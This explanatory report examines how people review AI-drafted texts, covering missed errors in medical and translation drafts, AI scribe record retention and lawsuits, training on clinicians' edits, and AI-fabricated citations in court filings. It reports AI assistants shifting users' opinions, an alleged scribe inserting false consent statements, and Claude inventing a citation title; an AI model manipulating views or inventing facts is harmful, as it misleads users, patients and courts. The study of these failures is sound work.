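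These experiments tested advice on diagnoses, which is simpler to accept or reject than a page of text. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) tested full reports, with more encouraging results. Three radiologists edited either a simulated AI draft or a standard template, and the researchers planted one to three errors in the drafts for half the cases. Accuracy was about the same with both. But there were only 30 reports written from AI drafts and 29 from templates, too few to rule out a considerable rise in serious errors.

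### Errors in machine translation

Translation provides stronger evidence about how people edit full texts that contain no planted errors, because a bilingual reviewer can check the whole machine translation against the original. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared how translators and experts in natural language processing (NLP) edited machine translations of specialised texts. The table shows what happened to passages that were wrong and to correct passages that an editor changed.

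| Machine's version | After editing | NLP experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Wrong | Changed, but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Wrong | Left alone | 68 | 131 |
| Correct | Changed to another correct version | 99 | 49 |
| Correct | Changed to something wrong | 33 | 26 |

The translators left 37 percent of the machine's errors unchanged (131 of 358), and the NLP experts left 19 percent (68 of 353). Some changes did not fix the error, so the final text was still wrong for 46 percent of the errors the translators faced and 28 percent of those the NLP experts faced. Knowledge of the subject may have helped more than skill in translation, though differences between individual editors could also explain some of the gap.

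An auditor who looked only at the changes would have seen almost no difference between the groups. About 61 percent of the NLP experts' changes corrected an error, compared with 64 percent of the translators' changes. The translators missed errors at a higher rate, but an auditor would have to check the passages they didn't change to see this.

### What laboratory conditions distort

The miss rates in an experiment depend on which errors the researchers plant. Far more physicians would notice an absurd instruction than a slightly outdated vaccine schedule. Biro and colleagues planted four plausible errors, but a two-thirds miss rate for those four doesn't mean that doctors miss two thirds of all AI errors. The sample was also small, and 13 misses among 20 physicians are compatible with a true rate of about 43 to 82 percent.

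Errors are usually more frequent in experiments than in practice. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, 4 of the 18 replies (22 percent) were faulty, while 5.3 percent of the UC Davis drafts had a serious error. People who keep finding mistakes have a reason to stay alert, so doctors using a more reliable tool might miss a larger share of its errors. Biro and colleagues suspected that the many correct replies had made physicians less vigilant even in their experiment.

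Similarly, two of the 19 writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed began accepting suggestions before reading them to the end, after several earlier ones had been good. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately used this tendency in their mammography experiment. As *Augmentation or erosion?* explains, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility before the wrong ones began.

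Other laboratory conditions probably make people less careful than they would be at work. A physician answering a fictitious patient can't harm anyone, and has no memory of earlier visits to check the draft against. But participants also know that researchers will examine their work. It isn't clear whether these effects together make the laboratory miss rate too high or too low.

Clinicians may also ignore a draft in practice. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) tracked 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used 19.4 percent of the AI drafts for patient messages. Because clinicians may reject many of the bad drafts, a missed-error rate from an experiment in which everyone has to deal with every draft doesn't necessarily apply to all the drafts a hospital's AI produces.

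Experiments are better for comparing safeguards because researchers can change the safeguard while keeping the task the same. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people office-writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, others considered what would happen if one of its steps changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

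The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to participants' mental effort, but participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful. A department that chooses a safeguard based on staff preference could therefore pick the less effective one.

### Slanted assistants and later opinions

An AI draft can influence its editor without containing any factual error. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned about a third to write alone, a third to use an assistant slanted in favour of social media, and a third to use one slanted against it. The assistants ran on GPT-3 and suggested how to continue whenever a writer paused.

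Participants whose AI assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and those whose assistant was critical were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On average, participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5 percent whole from the assistant. The effect was largest among people who finished quickly, but still substantial among those who took four to six minutes.

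Their opinions shifted as well. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of those who used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. Both effects were small (about a fifth of a standard deviation), and the survey can't show whether they lasted beyond the session.

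Participants were assigned to assistants at random, so the shift in opinions is stronger evidence of influence than the correlations Bhat and colleagues later found in this experiment's logs.

A newer study reproduced the shift on other topics. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments, published in March 2026, in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Those who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a 1-to-5 scale than those who didn't. About three quarters of the people who received AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

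The views of people who had accepted none of the suggestions also shifted. Their finished essays contained no text inserted by the AI, so comparing the essays with the suggestions would have revealed no influence. This result is tentative because people who reject every suggestion may differ from other writers in ways that random assignment doesn't balance. But it fits the interviews by Bhat and colleagues, in which writers described arguing against suggestions they had rejected.

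Warning people about the AI's bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent its suggestions from shifting their opinions, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The suggestions also changed opinions more than giving people ready-made arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people persuading themselves as they write the arguments. If so, a text that someone has partly written would influence them more than one they have only read.

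### Ordinary assistants and the need for a control

One objection to these experiments is that the researchers told the AI to take sides, while most people who draft a report or letter with AI use an ordinary commercial model. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested 2025 versions of three such models, Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*.

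In the main study, 1,501 British adults each rated their agreement with three political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each proposal. One of the AI models then wrote a new paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 readers, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and their supposed writers.

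Participants edited the AI's paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and most of the edits were minor. Yet when readers saw the AI-assisted paragraphs, they rated the writers 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme and 7.8 points more confident than when they saw paragraphs the same people had written themselves. Readers also thought the writers were better educated and had higher incomes. These differences were smaller when the model rewrote the person's own paragraph, but they didn't disappear.

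For most of these paragraphs, the writer left the draft unchanged and approved it as a statement of their own opinion. An auditor might not find a false sentence in them. Röttger and colleagues could see the difference only because they also had a paragraph the same person had written without AI.

Some of these differences may not be distortions. Participants preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63 percent of the time, and about half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better. Some may hold strong views but express them timidly, so a more forceful paragraph could be more accurate. But on average the AI made participants' political opinions seem more extreme, and they generally disliked the idea of it doing so.

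As in the experiments with slanted assistants, warnings had no reliable effect. Röttger and colleagues warned some participants that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme, but those participants edited the text about as rarely as the others. The safeguard tested by Ghosh and colleagues required people to answer questions about the AI's plan, which may explain why it worked better than a notice they could dismiss. Political paragraphs written for a paid online study carry lower stakes than a police report, and people might edit more when their job depends on the result.

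A control group can show that an assistant influenced people, but not which people. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, about ten more people in every hundred said that social media is good after using the favourable assistant than after writing alone. The researchers logged what each person typed, which suggestions appeared and which ones they accepted, but nobody could use these logs to identify the people the assistant had influenced. Some people who used the assistant and praised social media would have done so anyway, and their records could look the same as those of people whose minds the AI had changed.

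Röttger and colleagues could compare two texts by the same person because each participant wrote alone first. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the 2026 experiments with slanted suggestions, told Science News that he too writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI for help, so that he at least knows the original idea was his.

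## What health systems keep after a note is signed

A visit documented with an AI scribe produces an audio recording, a transcript, the AI's first draft and the signed note. The signed note becomes part of the patient's medical record and is kept for as long as the record is. Health systems and vendors usually delete the recording and transcript within three months. Whether they keep the first draft depends largely on where the clinician edits it.

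### How long the recordings last

The vendor EverHealth deletes the audio as soon as the clinician finalises the note. UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, according to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* UC Davis Health's *Clinical Note-Taking Technology* gives a 30-day limit for recordings, and UCSF Health also promises permanent deletion within 30 days. Microsoft's AI scribe, Dragon Copilot, keeps audio and transcripts for up to 90 days, according to the company's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot*. The Ottawa Hospital in Canada gives the same limit in *Microsoft Dragon Copilot*.

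Other vendors keep far more. Under its *Data retention policy*, Commure keeps audio, transcripts and generated notes for six years, even if the user deletes them from the account. Under Athelas' *Scribe retention policy*, the software deletes nothing until a medical practice sets a retention limit.

Under NHS England's March 2026 guidance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, an organisation could delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary as accurate. The organisation may keep them longer if it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy.

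| Organisation | Material | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| EverHealth | Audio | Until the note is final |
| NHS England (guidance) | Audio and transcript | Until sign-off, or longer for safety monitoring |
| UCLA Health | Audio and transcript | 14 days |
| UC Davis Health | Audio | 30 days |
| UCSF Health | Audio | Up to 30 days |
| Microsoft (Dragon Copilot) | Audio and transcript | Up to 90 days |
| The Ottawa Hospital | Audio and other identifiable data | Up to 90 days |
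| Commure | Audio, transcript and generated notes | 6 years |
| Athelas | All scribe data | No limit unless the practice sets one |

If a patient reads the note the next day and complains within a week, the recording would still exist under most of these policies. UCLA, UC Davis and UCSF would no longer have it if the patient learned of an error from another doctor two months later. Malpractice suits often begin a year or more after the visit, when only Commure and Athelas, of the organisations in the table, would normally still have the recording.

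Commure says it keeps data for six years because of data retention regulations, which probably means HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. *All about AI scribes*, a guide from the law firm McDermott, mentions HIPAA's six-year retention period. But that rule applies mainly to compliance paperwork, such as privacy policies, and vendors that delete audio within weeks evidently don't think it covers recordings of visits.

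A recording can also exist without the clinician being able to use it. In one answer in *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs*, Microsoft states that it doesn't retain audio after processing, so nurses can't play it back. In another, it states that it retains audio for up to 90 days. The second answer matches Microsoft's general policy, so the company probably keeps the audio but doesn't give nurses access to it. Nurses can read the transcript, but only until their shift ends. Many US institutions never receive the audio from their scribe vendors, according to IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient group's blog summary of an article in the New England Journal of Medicine.

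### Where the first draft goes

The software may overwrite the draft before anyone edits it. According to Microsoft's *DAX Copilot FAQs* (2024), which describe an earlier version of the scribe, a clinician who makes a second recording for the same visit gets a new summary that combines both recordings. DAX Copilot stops accepting new recordings for that summary once the clinician starts editing it. Anyone who later compared the new summary with the signed note would miss what the AI wrote first. Draft One has the same problem when a police officer regenerates a report.

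The vendor may keep the draft temporarily. DAX Copilot shows summaries and transcripts to clinicians for 30 days, then deletes them from its apps. For the nurses' version of Dragon Copilot, Microsoft keeps draft content for up to 90 days, the same limit as for audio.

The patient record system may also store the draft, as UC Irvine's did, which let researchers there compare so many drafts with signed notes. It isn't clear how common this is. Majid Afshar, a doctor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told the Oman Observer that the draft note stays in the record along with the doctor's edits. But according to the same article, no "raw AI notes" should remain on file long term, so Afshar may have meant only the edited text.

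NHS England's guidance tells organisations to delete material from other storage locations once it has reached the health record, so that no duplicates remain. It has no separate rule for first drafts. If a clinician edits the draft, the original is not a duplicate, but an organisation following this advice would probably delete it anyway. California requires police to keep an AI first draft for as long as they keep the final report.

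### The case for deletion

Privacy is the best reason to delete. According to Physicians Practice (2026), each visit leaves a vendor with an audio stream, a transcript, a draft and data about the visit, in addition to the note. Someone who breaks into the vendor's systems may get the whole conversation instead of a doctor's summary. For a mental health visit, the added harm could be severe. An expert interviewed for The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) warned that such information can hurt people in child custody cases, immigration matters and applications for jobs or security clearances.

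First drafts carry some of the same risk, because they contain things the clinician took out. NHS England advises professionals to remove information about other people if it doesn't belong in the patient's record. A hospital that keeps the unedited draft keeps that information too. The UC Irvine draft, for example, included a nurse's conversation about a different patient's chemotherapy.

Some patients also didn't agree to the recording. Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, after learning from his notes that an AI scribe had recorded his July 2025 appointment. He alleges that the scribe, Abridge, automatically added false statements to patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented" (KPBS, 2025). Sharp allegedly told him that the vendor kept audio for about 30 days and couldn't delete it immediately on request, according to Fisher Phillips'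 *New class action targets healthcare AI recordings*. Saucedo seeks to represent a group that may exceed 100,000 patients.

These are allegations, but they show how privacy and evidence can conflict. The recording Saucedo objected to would be the best evidence of whether anyone had asked for his consent. A stored first draft would show whether the consent statement was already in the note when the clinician opened it. If Sharp had deleted everything on the day of the visit, Saucedo would have had more privacy but less evidence.

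Saving storage space is a weak reason to delete visit recordings or first drafts. IPCSG mentions a health system that used AI scribes for more than 2.5 million visits in a year. If each visit lasted 15 minutes and the audio used 32 kilobits a second, enough for clear speech, the recordings would take up about nine terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. First drafts of notes, like first drafts of police reports, take up far less space.

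US institutions' main reason seems to be legal liability. In *Always On* (2025), Byrne, a risk manager at the malpractice insurer ProAssurance, advises doctors that any complete recording they keep will "undoubtedly be discoverable", meaning that the other side in a lawsuit could demand it. He warns that even a small mismatch between the recording and the note could make the whole medical record look unreliable, or suggest that the doctor hadn't reviewed the AI's draft properly. He sees "scant justification" for keeping the audio once the note is accurately in the record.

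### The case for keeping

Byrne's advice assumes that the note is accurate, and the recording is the best way to check that. If a note wrongly lists a blood thinner among a patient's medications, another doctor may cancel the patient's operation. The patient can dispute the entry, but without a recording the hospital can check it only against the patient's memory and the doctor's.

A recording can also help the doctor. Suppose a patient claims that nobody warned them about a drug's side effects, and the note doesn't mention a warning. If the doctor gave one aloud, the recording would show it. Hippo Education's *Medical Malpractice and AI Scribing Apps*, a company blog post, mentions this use of stored audio. Byrne describes only cases in which the recording hurts the doctor. Those cases are real, but whether recordings help doctors overall depends on how often they contradict the notes, and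 neither source gives figures for that.

Some of the settlements Byrne wants to prevent may be fair to patients, even though they are bad for the insurer. For example, a recording might show that a doctor signed a false note without reading it. An insurer has good reason to advise its customers as Byrne does, but a hospital also has to consider its patients' safety.

For safety audits, a hospital could keep the recording, transcript, first draft and signed note for just a random sample of visits until reviewers had checked them, and delete the rest on schedule. NHS England's exception for monitoring a tool's safety and accuracy seems to allow this. But NHS England also suggests telling patients that the recording "will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate". A hospital that kept a sample would have to change that wording.

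Reviewers would also have to pick the sample before the hospital deletes the recordings. If a hospital deletes recordings after 30 days and discovers in June that its AI scribe has been getting drug doses wrong since January, it can't sample January's recordings.

### What courts and patients can obtain

A Washington State court has ruled on a patient's request for a scribe recording. In spring 2026, Gail Renee Raphael had a telehealth visit with a physician at The Vancouver Clinic. They discussed the physician's unsuccessful attempts to find Raphael a rheumatologist, and at the end the physician told her she was withdrawing as her doctor. Raphael asked for the recording, and the clinic refused.

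Washington law gives patients a right to their recorded health information, except for information that a provider compiles and uses solely for purposes such as quality assurance or administration. In the American Medical Association article *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, Henry reports that a judge applied this exception on 7 August 2026. The judge found that using a recording to help write the note was an "administrative purpose", so a clinic didn't have to hand it over.

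The American Medical Association and two Washington medical groups had supported the clinic. They compared scribe recordings to dictation and handwritten notes, temporary aids that contain no professional judgment, and they want all such aids protected from discovery. The comparison fits an AI's first draft fairly well, since no professional has approved it, but it fits the recording much less well because doctors often state their judgment aloud during a visit. Raphael's recording would contain the physician's own words about withdrawing.

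The ruling concerns what patients can request under one state's records law. It doesn't decide what a plaintiff could obtain in a malpractice suit, where courts usually ask whether material is relevant and whether a legal privilege protects it. Because it is a trial court decision, it also doesn't bind other judges.

According to McDermott, HIPAA gives patients no right to see drafts of their records, but recordings and transcripts may count as part of the record, depending on how clinicians use them. English patients have clearer rights. NHS England states that they can request audio, transcripts, notes and summaries, and that an organisation must pause deletion once it receives a request. An English patient in Raphael's position could probably get the recording if she asked in time. But many patients first see the note after the clinician has signed it, and by then the organisation may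 have deleted the audio.

The law is less settled for unsigned drafts. Microsoft says that whether drafts a nurse never filed are open to discovery depends on the organisation's policies, its record system and local law. A hospital can decide what belongs in its official medical record, but it can't use that decision to keep relevant evidence from a court.

Lawyers will probably ask for the system logs in any case. Byrne writes that nearly all malpractice suits include a request for the electronic record's metadata, which can show when somebody opened, edited and signed a note. Suppose the log shows that a doctor signed a note 20 seconds after the draft appeared. If the hospital kept the draft and the recording, the doctor might be able to show that the draft was short and correct. If it kept only the log, the doctor may appear to have accepted the draft without editing it, and will have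 little evidence to offer in response. Deleting drafts while keeping logs can therefore leave a careful doctor worse off than keeping both.

In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah quoted in Healthcare IT News*, lawyer Alaap Shah suggests keeping clinician-reviewed text in the medical record, drafts under a retention policy, and logs and confidence scores in technical systems. His colleague Jim Flynn warns that keeping too much also creates legal exposure. Separate storage suits doctors because it keeps old drafts from cluttering a patient's chart, but it works for an auditor only if the hospital can still match each draft to its note and log entries.

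Once a hospital expects a lawsuit, it generally has to preserve relevant evidence, including evidence its vendor holds. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026) advises hospitals to cover retention, deletion and litigation holds (instructions to preserve such evidence) in vendor contracts. Otherwise, if a hospital's lawyers tell staff on day 20 to save everything, the vendor's software may still delete a recording on day 30. Under the terms in Microsoft's *Use cases*, the customer accepts responsibility for anything lost through scheduled deletion. Byrne argues that following a consistent deletion policy should protect a practice from accusations of destroying evidence. That is plausible for routine deletions before a dispute, but not for deletions after a patient's lawyer has written to the practice.

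### A draft without its recording

Many hospitals could keep drafts for years while deleting recordings within weeks. This would protect patients' privacy better than keeping both, and an auditor could still see what the clinician changed, though often not why.

Suppose an AI draft states that a patient "denies chest pain", and the signed note states that the patient has chest pain when climbing stairs. The AI may have got the patient's answer wrong, or the patient may have mentioned the pain on the way out, after the recording stopped. Or the doctor may have changed the note weeks later, after the patient had a heart attack. The log could confirm or rule out the late change, but only the recording or transcript could show whether the AI made a mistake.

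Real notes often contain edits of this kind. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied edits to 30,000 notes drafted by an AI scribe at several US institutions. They estimate that more than 45 percent of the notes had at least one "ungrounded" edit, meaning one that nothing in the AI's input supports. Each of these edits may still have been correct, for example because the clinician had examined the patient, seen a later test result or spoken to a colleague.

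In roughly 46 percent of notes, the clinician added something the AI had no way of knowing, so a hospital that had only drafts and signed notes would be wrong to count every addition as something the AI had missed. The estimate comes from a language model that flagged 57 percent of the notes. One of the researchers checked 20 by hand and judged the model right in 80 percent of cases, which gives 45.6 percent. With such a small check, the figure could easily be ten percentage points lower, but that would still be a large share of notes.

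### Using clinicians' edits to train the AI

Another reason for vendors to keep drafts is that each edit shows how a professional would change the AI's text. Microsoft collects clinicians' changes and the signed notes from Dragon Copilot, anonymises selected data within 90 days and uses the result to improve its models. The earlier DAX Copilot learned only from edits that clinicians made in its own apps. If a doctor copied a draft into the patient record and corrected ten errors there, the system learned nothing from those corrections, and the draft would have appeared to the vendor to need none.

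Jeong and colleagues tested whether training on edits improves an AI. Most of them work at Abridge, Carnegie Mellon University or both. They used simulated edits because real ones are private, but based the simulation on patterns in the 30,000 real notes.

They first split the differences between each draft and its final version into separate edits, each made for one reason, and then developed three pairs of labels.

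| Label | What it separates |
|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | Changes to medical content from changes to format or style |
| Grounded or ungrounded | Changes the AI's source material supports from changes it doesn't |
| Global or personal | Changes that would improve notes generally from one clinician's preferences |

Clinical edits include correcting an error, adding missing information, cutting unnecessary detail, making a term more specific and changing how certain a statement sounds. Personal edits include using bullet points or listing a patient's problems in the clinician's preferred order.

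The training data came from 5,821 hospital stays in MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised hospital records. Three small AI models read the earlier notes from each stay and drafted a summary of what had happened to the patient. A much stronger model, GPT-5.5, then edited the draft in place of a clinician. It first changed the medical content to match the summary a real clinician had written, then changed the style to match. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and found them all reasonable.

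GPT-5.5 also labelled the edits, and it had the patient's earlier notes to check whether each edit was grounded. Human experts agreed with its labels for whether the content was clinical on 18 of 24 edits, and in one comparison they agreed with its labels for whether the edit was grounded on 117 of 150. They agreed on only 13 of 25 about whether an edit was global or personal. The experts were unanimous on 16 of those 25, so the low agreement may be partly because the distinction is unclear. It is often a matter of opinion whether a doctor who shortens a diagnosis is expressing a preference or fixing a fault.

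The researchers trained three copies of each small model. They trained the first on all the edits. Before training the second, they undid every ungrounded clinical edit, and before training the third, they also undid the personal ones.

Training on all the edits made the summaries more like those of clinicians but less faithful to the patients' notes.

| Model | Overlap with clinician's medical terms (0 to 1) | Accuracy score (1 to 5) |
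|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

Training a model on edited summaries can lead it to invent facts, because those summaries contain facts the model never received. If a clinician adds a blood result that isn't in the earlier notes, the model has no way to learn where to find it, but can learn that good summaries contain blood results and start making them up.

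Undoing the ungrounded edits mostly solved this problem. The models kept much of their improvement and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays. For eight stays, they judged the original model's summary better supported by the notes than the summary from the model trained on all edits. The model trained without ungrounded edits did at least as well as the original on this measure for nine stays, even though its summaries were longer (about 220 words for Qwen instead of 109), which gave it more chances to make mistakes.

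Undoing the personal edits as well gave the best accuracy for two of the three models, but overlap with the clinicians' summaries improved less. In the nurse practitioners' comparison, this version was at least as well supported as the original model in six stays out of ten. Since the labels for personal edits matched expert opinion only about half the time, the study can't reliably show whether removing individual preferences helps.

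### When the editor was wrong

The filter removes some of the clinicians' mistakes. If a clinician adds a diagnosis that nothing in the notes supports, the filter undoes the edit before the model can learn from it. It may not catch the deletion of an important fact, because the deletion can look like a sensible cut.

The filter also can't correct an error carried over from the draft, because it only undoes edits. If the AI invents a drug allergy and the clinician doesn't notice, the allergy stays in the edited text, and training on that text rewards the model for inventing it. This may be a bigger problem in practice than in the study, where GPT-5.5 compared every draft with a reference summary. By contrast, most of the doctors in the experiment by Biro and colleagues missed any given error planted in their drafts.

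Undoing an edit can put an error back. Suppose the earlier notes list a blood thinner, and the AI includes it in the summary. The doctor deletes it after learning from the patient that another hospital stopped the drug. Nothing in the notes supports the deletion, so the filter may restore the drug. The restored text would be reasonable training data for a model that has only the notes, but it would not be a correct medical summary.

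Training on clinicians' edits also risks teaching an AI their habits. At UC Irvine, clinicians added more potentially stigmatising words than they removed. The recording may support a note that a patient "refused" treatment, so a check for unsupported facts wouldn't remove it. If a vendor trained an AI on thousands of such edits, the AI could start writing "refused" in its first drafts. The label for personal edits might catch some of these changes, but it was the least reliable of the three labels.

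### The patient's say

Patients may reasonably accept a recording that helps their doctor write a note without wanting a company to train AI on it. The Ottawa Hospital asks patients for explicit consent to the recording, and its patient page says they are also consenting to their information being used to train and develop the AI. Patients can refuse the scribe and get the same care, but the page offers no way to accept the scribe and refuse the training.

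NHS England lets clinicians rely on implied consent when they use a scribe for a patient's own care, as long as they tell the patient at the start. Its guidance doesn't cover training AI, which has different requirements. NHS England also tells organisations to make sure vendors don't use patient data for anything beyond that patient's care.

Elsewhere, what happens to the data depends on contracts that patients rarely see. According to The Markup, agreements between health systems and vendors differ on whether the vendor may train on recordings, whether it removes identities first and what happens to the data when the contract ends. Kaiser, a large US health system, says its data doesn't train AI. The suit against Sharp alleges that Abridge stores recordings to improve its AI, according to HealthExec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent*. Microsoft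 makes its customers solely responsible for getting any necessary consent, so patients who want to know what they agreed to have to ask the hospital.

If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital can ask Microsoft to delete everything it can still link to that patient. But Microsoft may anonymise the data at any time in the first 90 days, and it keeps whatever it has already anonymised. Those drafts and edits can still be used to improve the scribe, but neither the patient nor an auditor can use them to find out what happened to that patient's note.

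## Court filings: AI drafts, fabricated citations and confidentiality

*Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) reports that lawyers now routinely use generative AI. A brief written with its help may cite a judgment that doesn't exist or quote words that no judge wrote. These errors are easier to catch than a false detail in a police report or medical note, because anyone can check them against published judgments. A judge needs only the final version to find them. The first draft helps in working out where an error came from and whether anybody checked. But a lawyer's drafts reveal how the lawyer hopes to win, so courts are more reluctant to let the other side see them.

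### Lacey v. State Farm: nine bad citations

Jackie Lacey sued State Farm, accusing the insurer of acting in bad faith over a claim. State Farm withheld some internal documents as privileged, and the court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master (someone who handles part of a case for the judge) to deal with the dispute. In April 2025 he asked both sides for short briefs. Sworn statements from Lacey's lawyers, who came from the firms Ellis George and K&L Gates, are attached to Wilner's sanctions order in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal., 2025) and let readers trace the false citations from one text to the next.

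Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was busy preparing for another trial. He researched the question with CoCounsel, Google Gemini and Westlaw's AI tool. He compiled his notes into an outline and emailed it to two K&L Gates lawyers on 9 April without mentioning that he had used AI. Keian Vahedy, an associate there, drafted the brief from the outline and his own research. He checked the cases he had found himself but assumed somebody had already checked Copeland's. Copeland's firm filed the brief on 14 April.

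Wilner tried to look up the authorities and couldn't verify two of them. One was a long quotation that did not appear in the judgment cited for it, and the other was a case, *Booth v. Allstate*, that did not exist. He emailed the lawyers at about 4 p.m. By about 6 p.m. they had filed a new version that replaced both passages but still contained around half a dozen other AI errors. Vahedy wrote that the two references had been "inadvertently included".

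Wilner then ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath and to check every citation. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cited cases did not exist, and one of those, *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, was caught only in this check.

| Text | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Output of the three AI tools | Whether a tool or Copeland made each error |
| Copeland's outline, 9 April | That the false citations existed before K&L Gates began drafting |
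| Vahedy's draft, 11 April | Which citations he took from the outline and which he added |
| Version 1, 14 April | The false citations themselves |
| Version 2, the same afternoon | A garbled quotation in a brief whose only changes were supposedly cosmetic |
| Version 3, about 6 p.m. | That the lawyers had replaced only the two passages Wilner asked about |

The appendix to Wilner's order includes a version of the outline but none of the tools' output. Wilner describes the outline as AI-generated. Copeland described it as notes he had compiled, and swore that he couldn't tell whether a tool had given him false information or he had copied it wrongly. A person had already worked on the outline, so it is not a first draft in the strict sense. An invented case most likely came from an AI tool, but a hurried lawyer could easily get a page number wrong or put quotation marks around a paraphrase.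 The tools' output would have shown whether each error came from Copeland or from a tool, and from which of the three, which could be useful to other lawyers who use them.

A diff of versions 1 and 3 would show the two corrected citations but not the errors the lawyers missed, so it would look like careful review. Wilner thought this resubmission was perhaps the worst part of the affair, because the lawyers had already been warned and still did not mention AI.

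K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using each AI tool until they had completed training on it, and neither of its lawyers on the brief had access to one. An audit log at the firm would have correctly shown that they hadn't used AI, because the AI's errors came in by email from another firm. When lawyers pass text between firms, a draft record is useful only if the sender tells the recipient where the text came from.

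Wilner found that the lawyers' conduct was collectively "tantamount to bad faith". He struck their briefs, refused Lacey further help with the disputed documents, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. About $26,100 covered his own fees for dealing with the problem, and $5,000 went towards State Farm's legal costs. The lawyers had argued that the brief's legal propositions were sound even where the citations were not. Wilner called this a weak defence. The false authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, and he had nearly included them in an order.

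He imposed no penalty on any individual lawyer, because their admissions had been "full, fair, and sincere". Lacey lost the motion despite having done nothing wrong. The drafting history exposed the lawyers' careless resubmission, but it also supported their account of an honest mistake.

### Concord v. Anthropic: a title that changed in formatting

In *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, music publishers accuse Anthropic of using their lyrics to train its AI model, Claude. In spring 2025, the two sides disagreed about how large a sample of people's exchanges with Claude the company had to hand over. Anthropic's data scientist, Olivia Chen, proposed a margin of error of 25 percent, while the publishers wanted 5 percent. Both sides expected about six relevant exchanges in every 100,000. At that rate, the sample size is roughly 1.96² ÷ (0.00006 × margin²), which gives about a million exchanges for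 Chen's margin and 26 million for the publishers'.

One of Chen's footnotes cited a nonexistent article in *The American Statistician*. *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that the footnote gave the title as "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data" and listed Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel as authors. The link beside the citation led to a real article in the same journal, by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke, about confidence intervals for rare events.

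Anthropic's lawyer Dukanovic (2025) explained how this happened in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*. A colleague at her firm, Latham & Watkins, found the article through Google. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The Latham team then checked the citation by hand. They confirmed that the linked article supported Chen's point and corrected the volume and page numbers, but did not notice the wrong title and authors. They also missed smaller wording errors in two other citations.

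The team did check the citation, and a diff between Claude's version and the filed one would have shown real corrections. But an auditor who saw the corrected page numbers might reasonably have mistaken them for evidence that somebody had compared every part of the citation with the article. The checkers may have looked mainly for the errors they expected, and few people would expect a formatting request to change a title.

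In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (N.D. Cal., 2025), Judge Susan van Keulen accepted that the article was real and that a person had found it, so this was not a case of lawyers or experts handing their thinking over to AI. But she called the citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination" and could not see how a manual check had missed a completely different title. She struck the paragraph it supported and found that the mistake undermined the credibility of Chen's whole declaration. She then chose a margin of about 11.3 percent, which required 5 million records, roughly five times as many as Chen's margin would have. Both experts had agreed that any margin from 10 to 25 percent would be statistically valid, so nobody can tell how much the footnote affected the number of records.

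The publishers argued in reply that nobody yet knew how Chen had prepared her declaration or how much she had used Claude (Concord Music, 2025). Dukanovic's exchange with Claude would have answered part of this by showing whether the false title first appeared in Claude's reply. The publishers would have needed Chen's own drafts and prompts to find out whether she had used Claude elsewhere. At the court's direction, Latham preserved everything related to the declaration, and Dukanovic understood that Anthropic had done the same.

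### Privilege and work product

Lawyers have two main ways to keep documents from the other side. *Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. If a client asks her lawyer whether she is likely to lose, she can keep both the question and the answer private.

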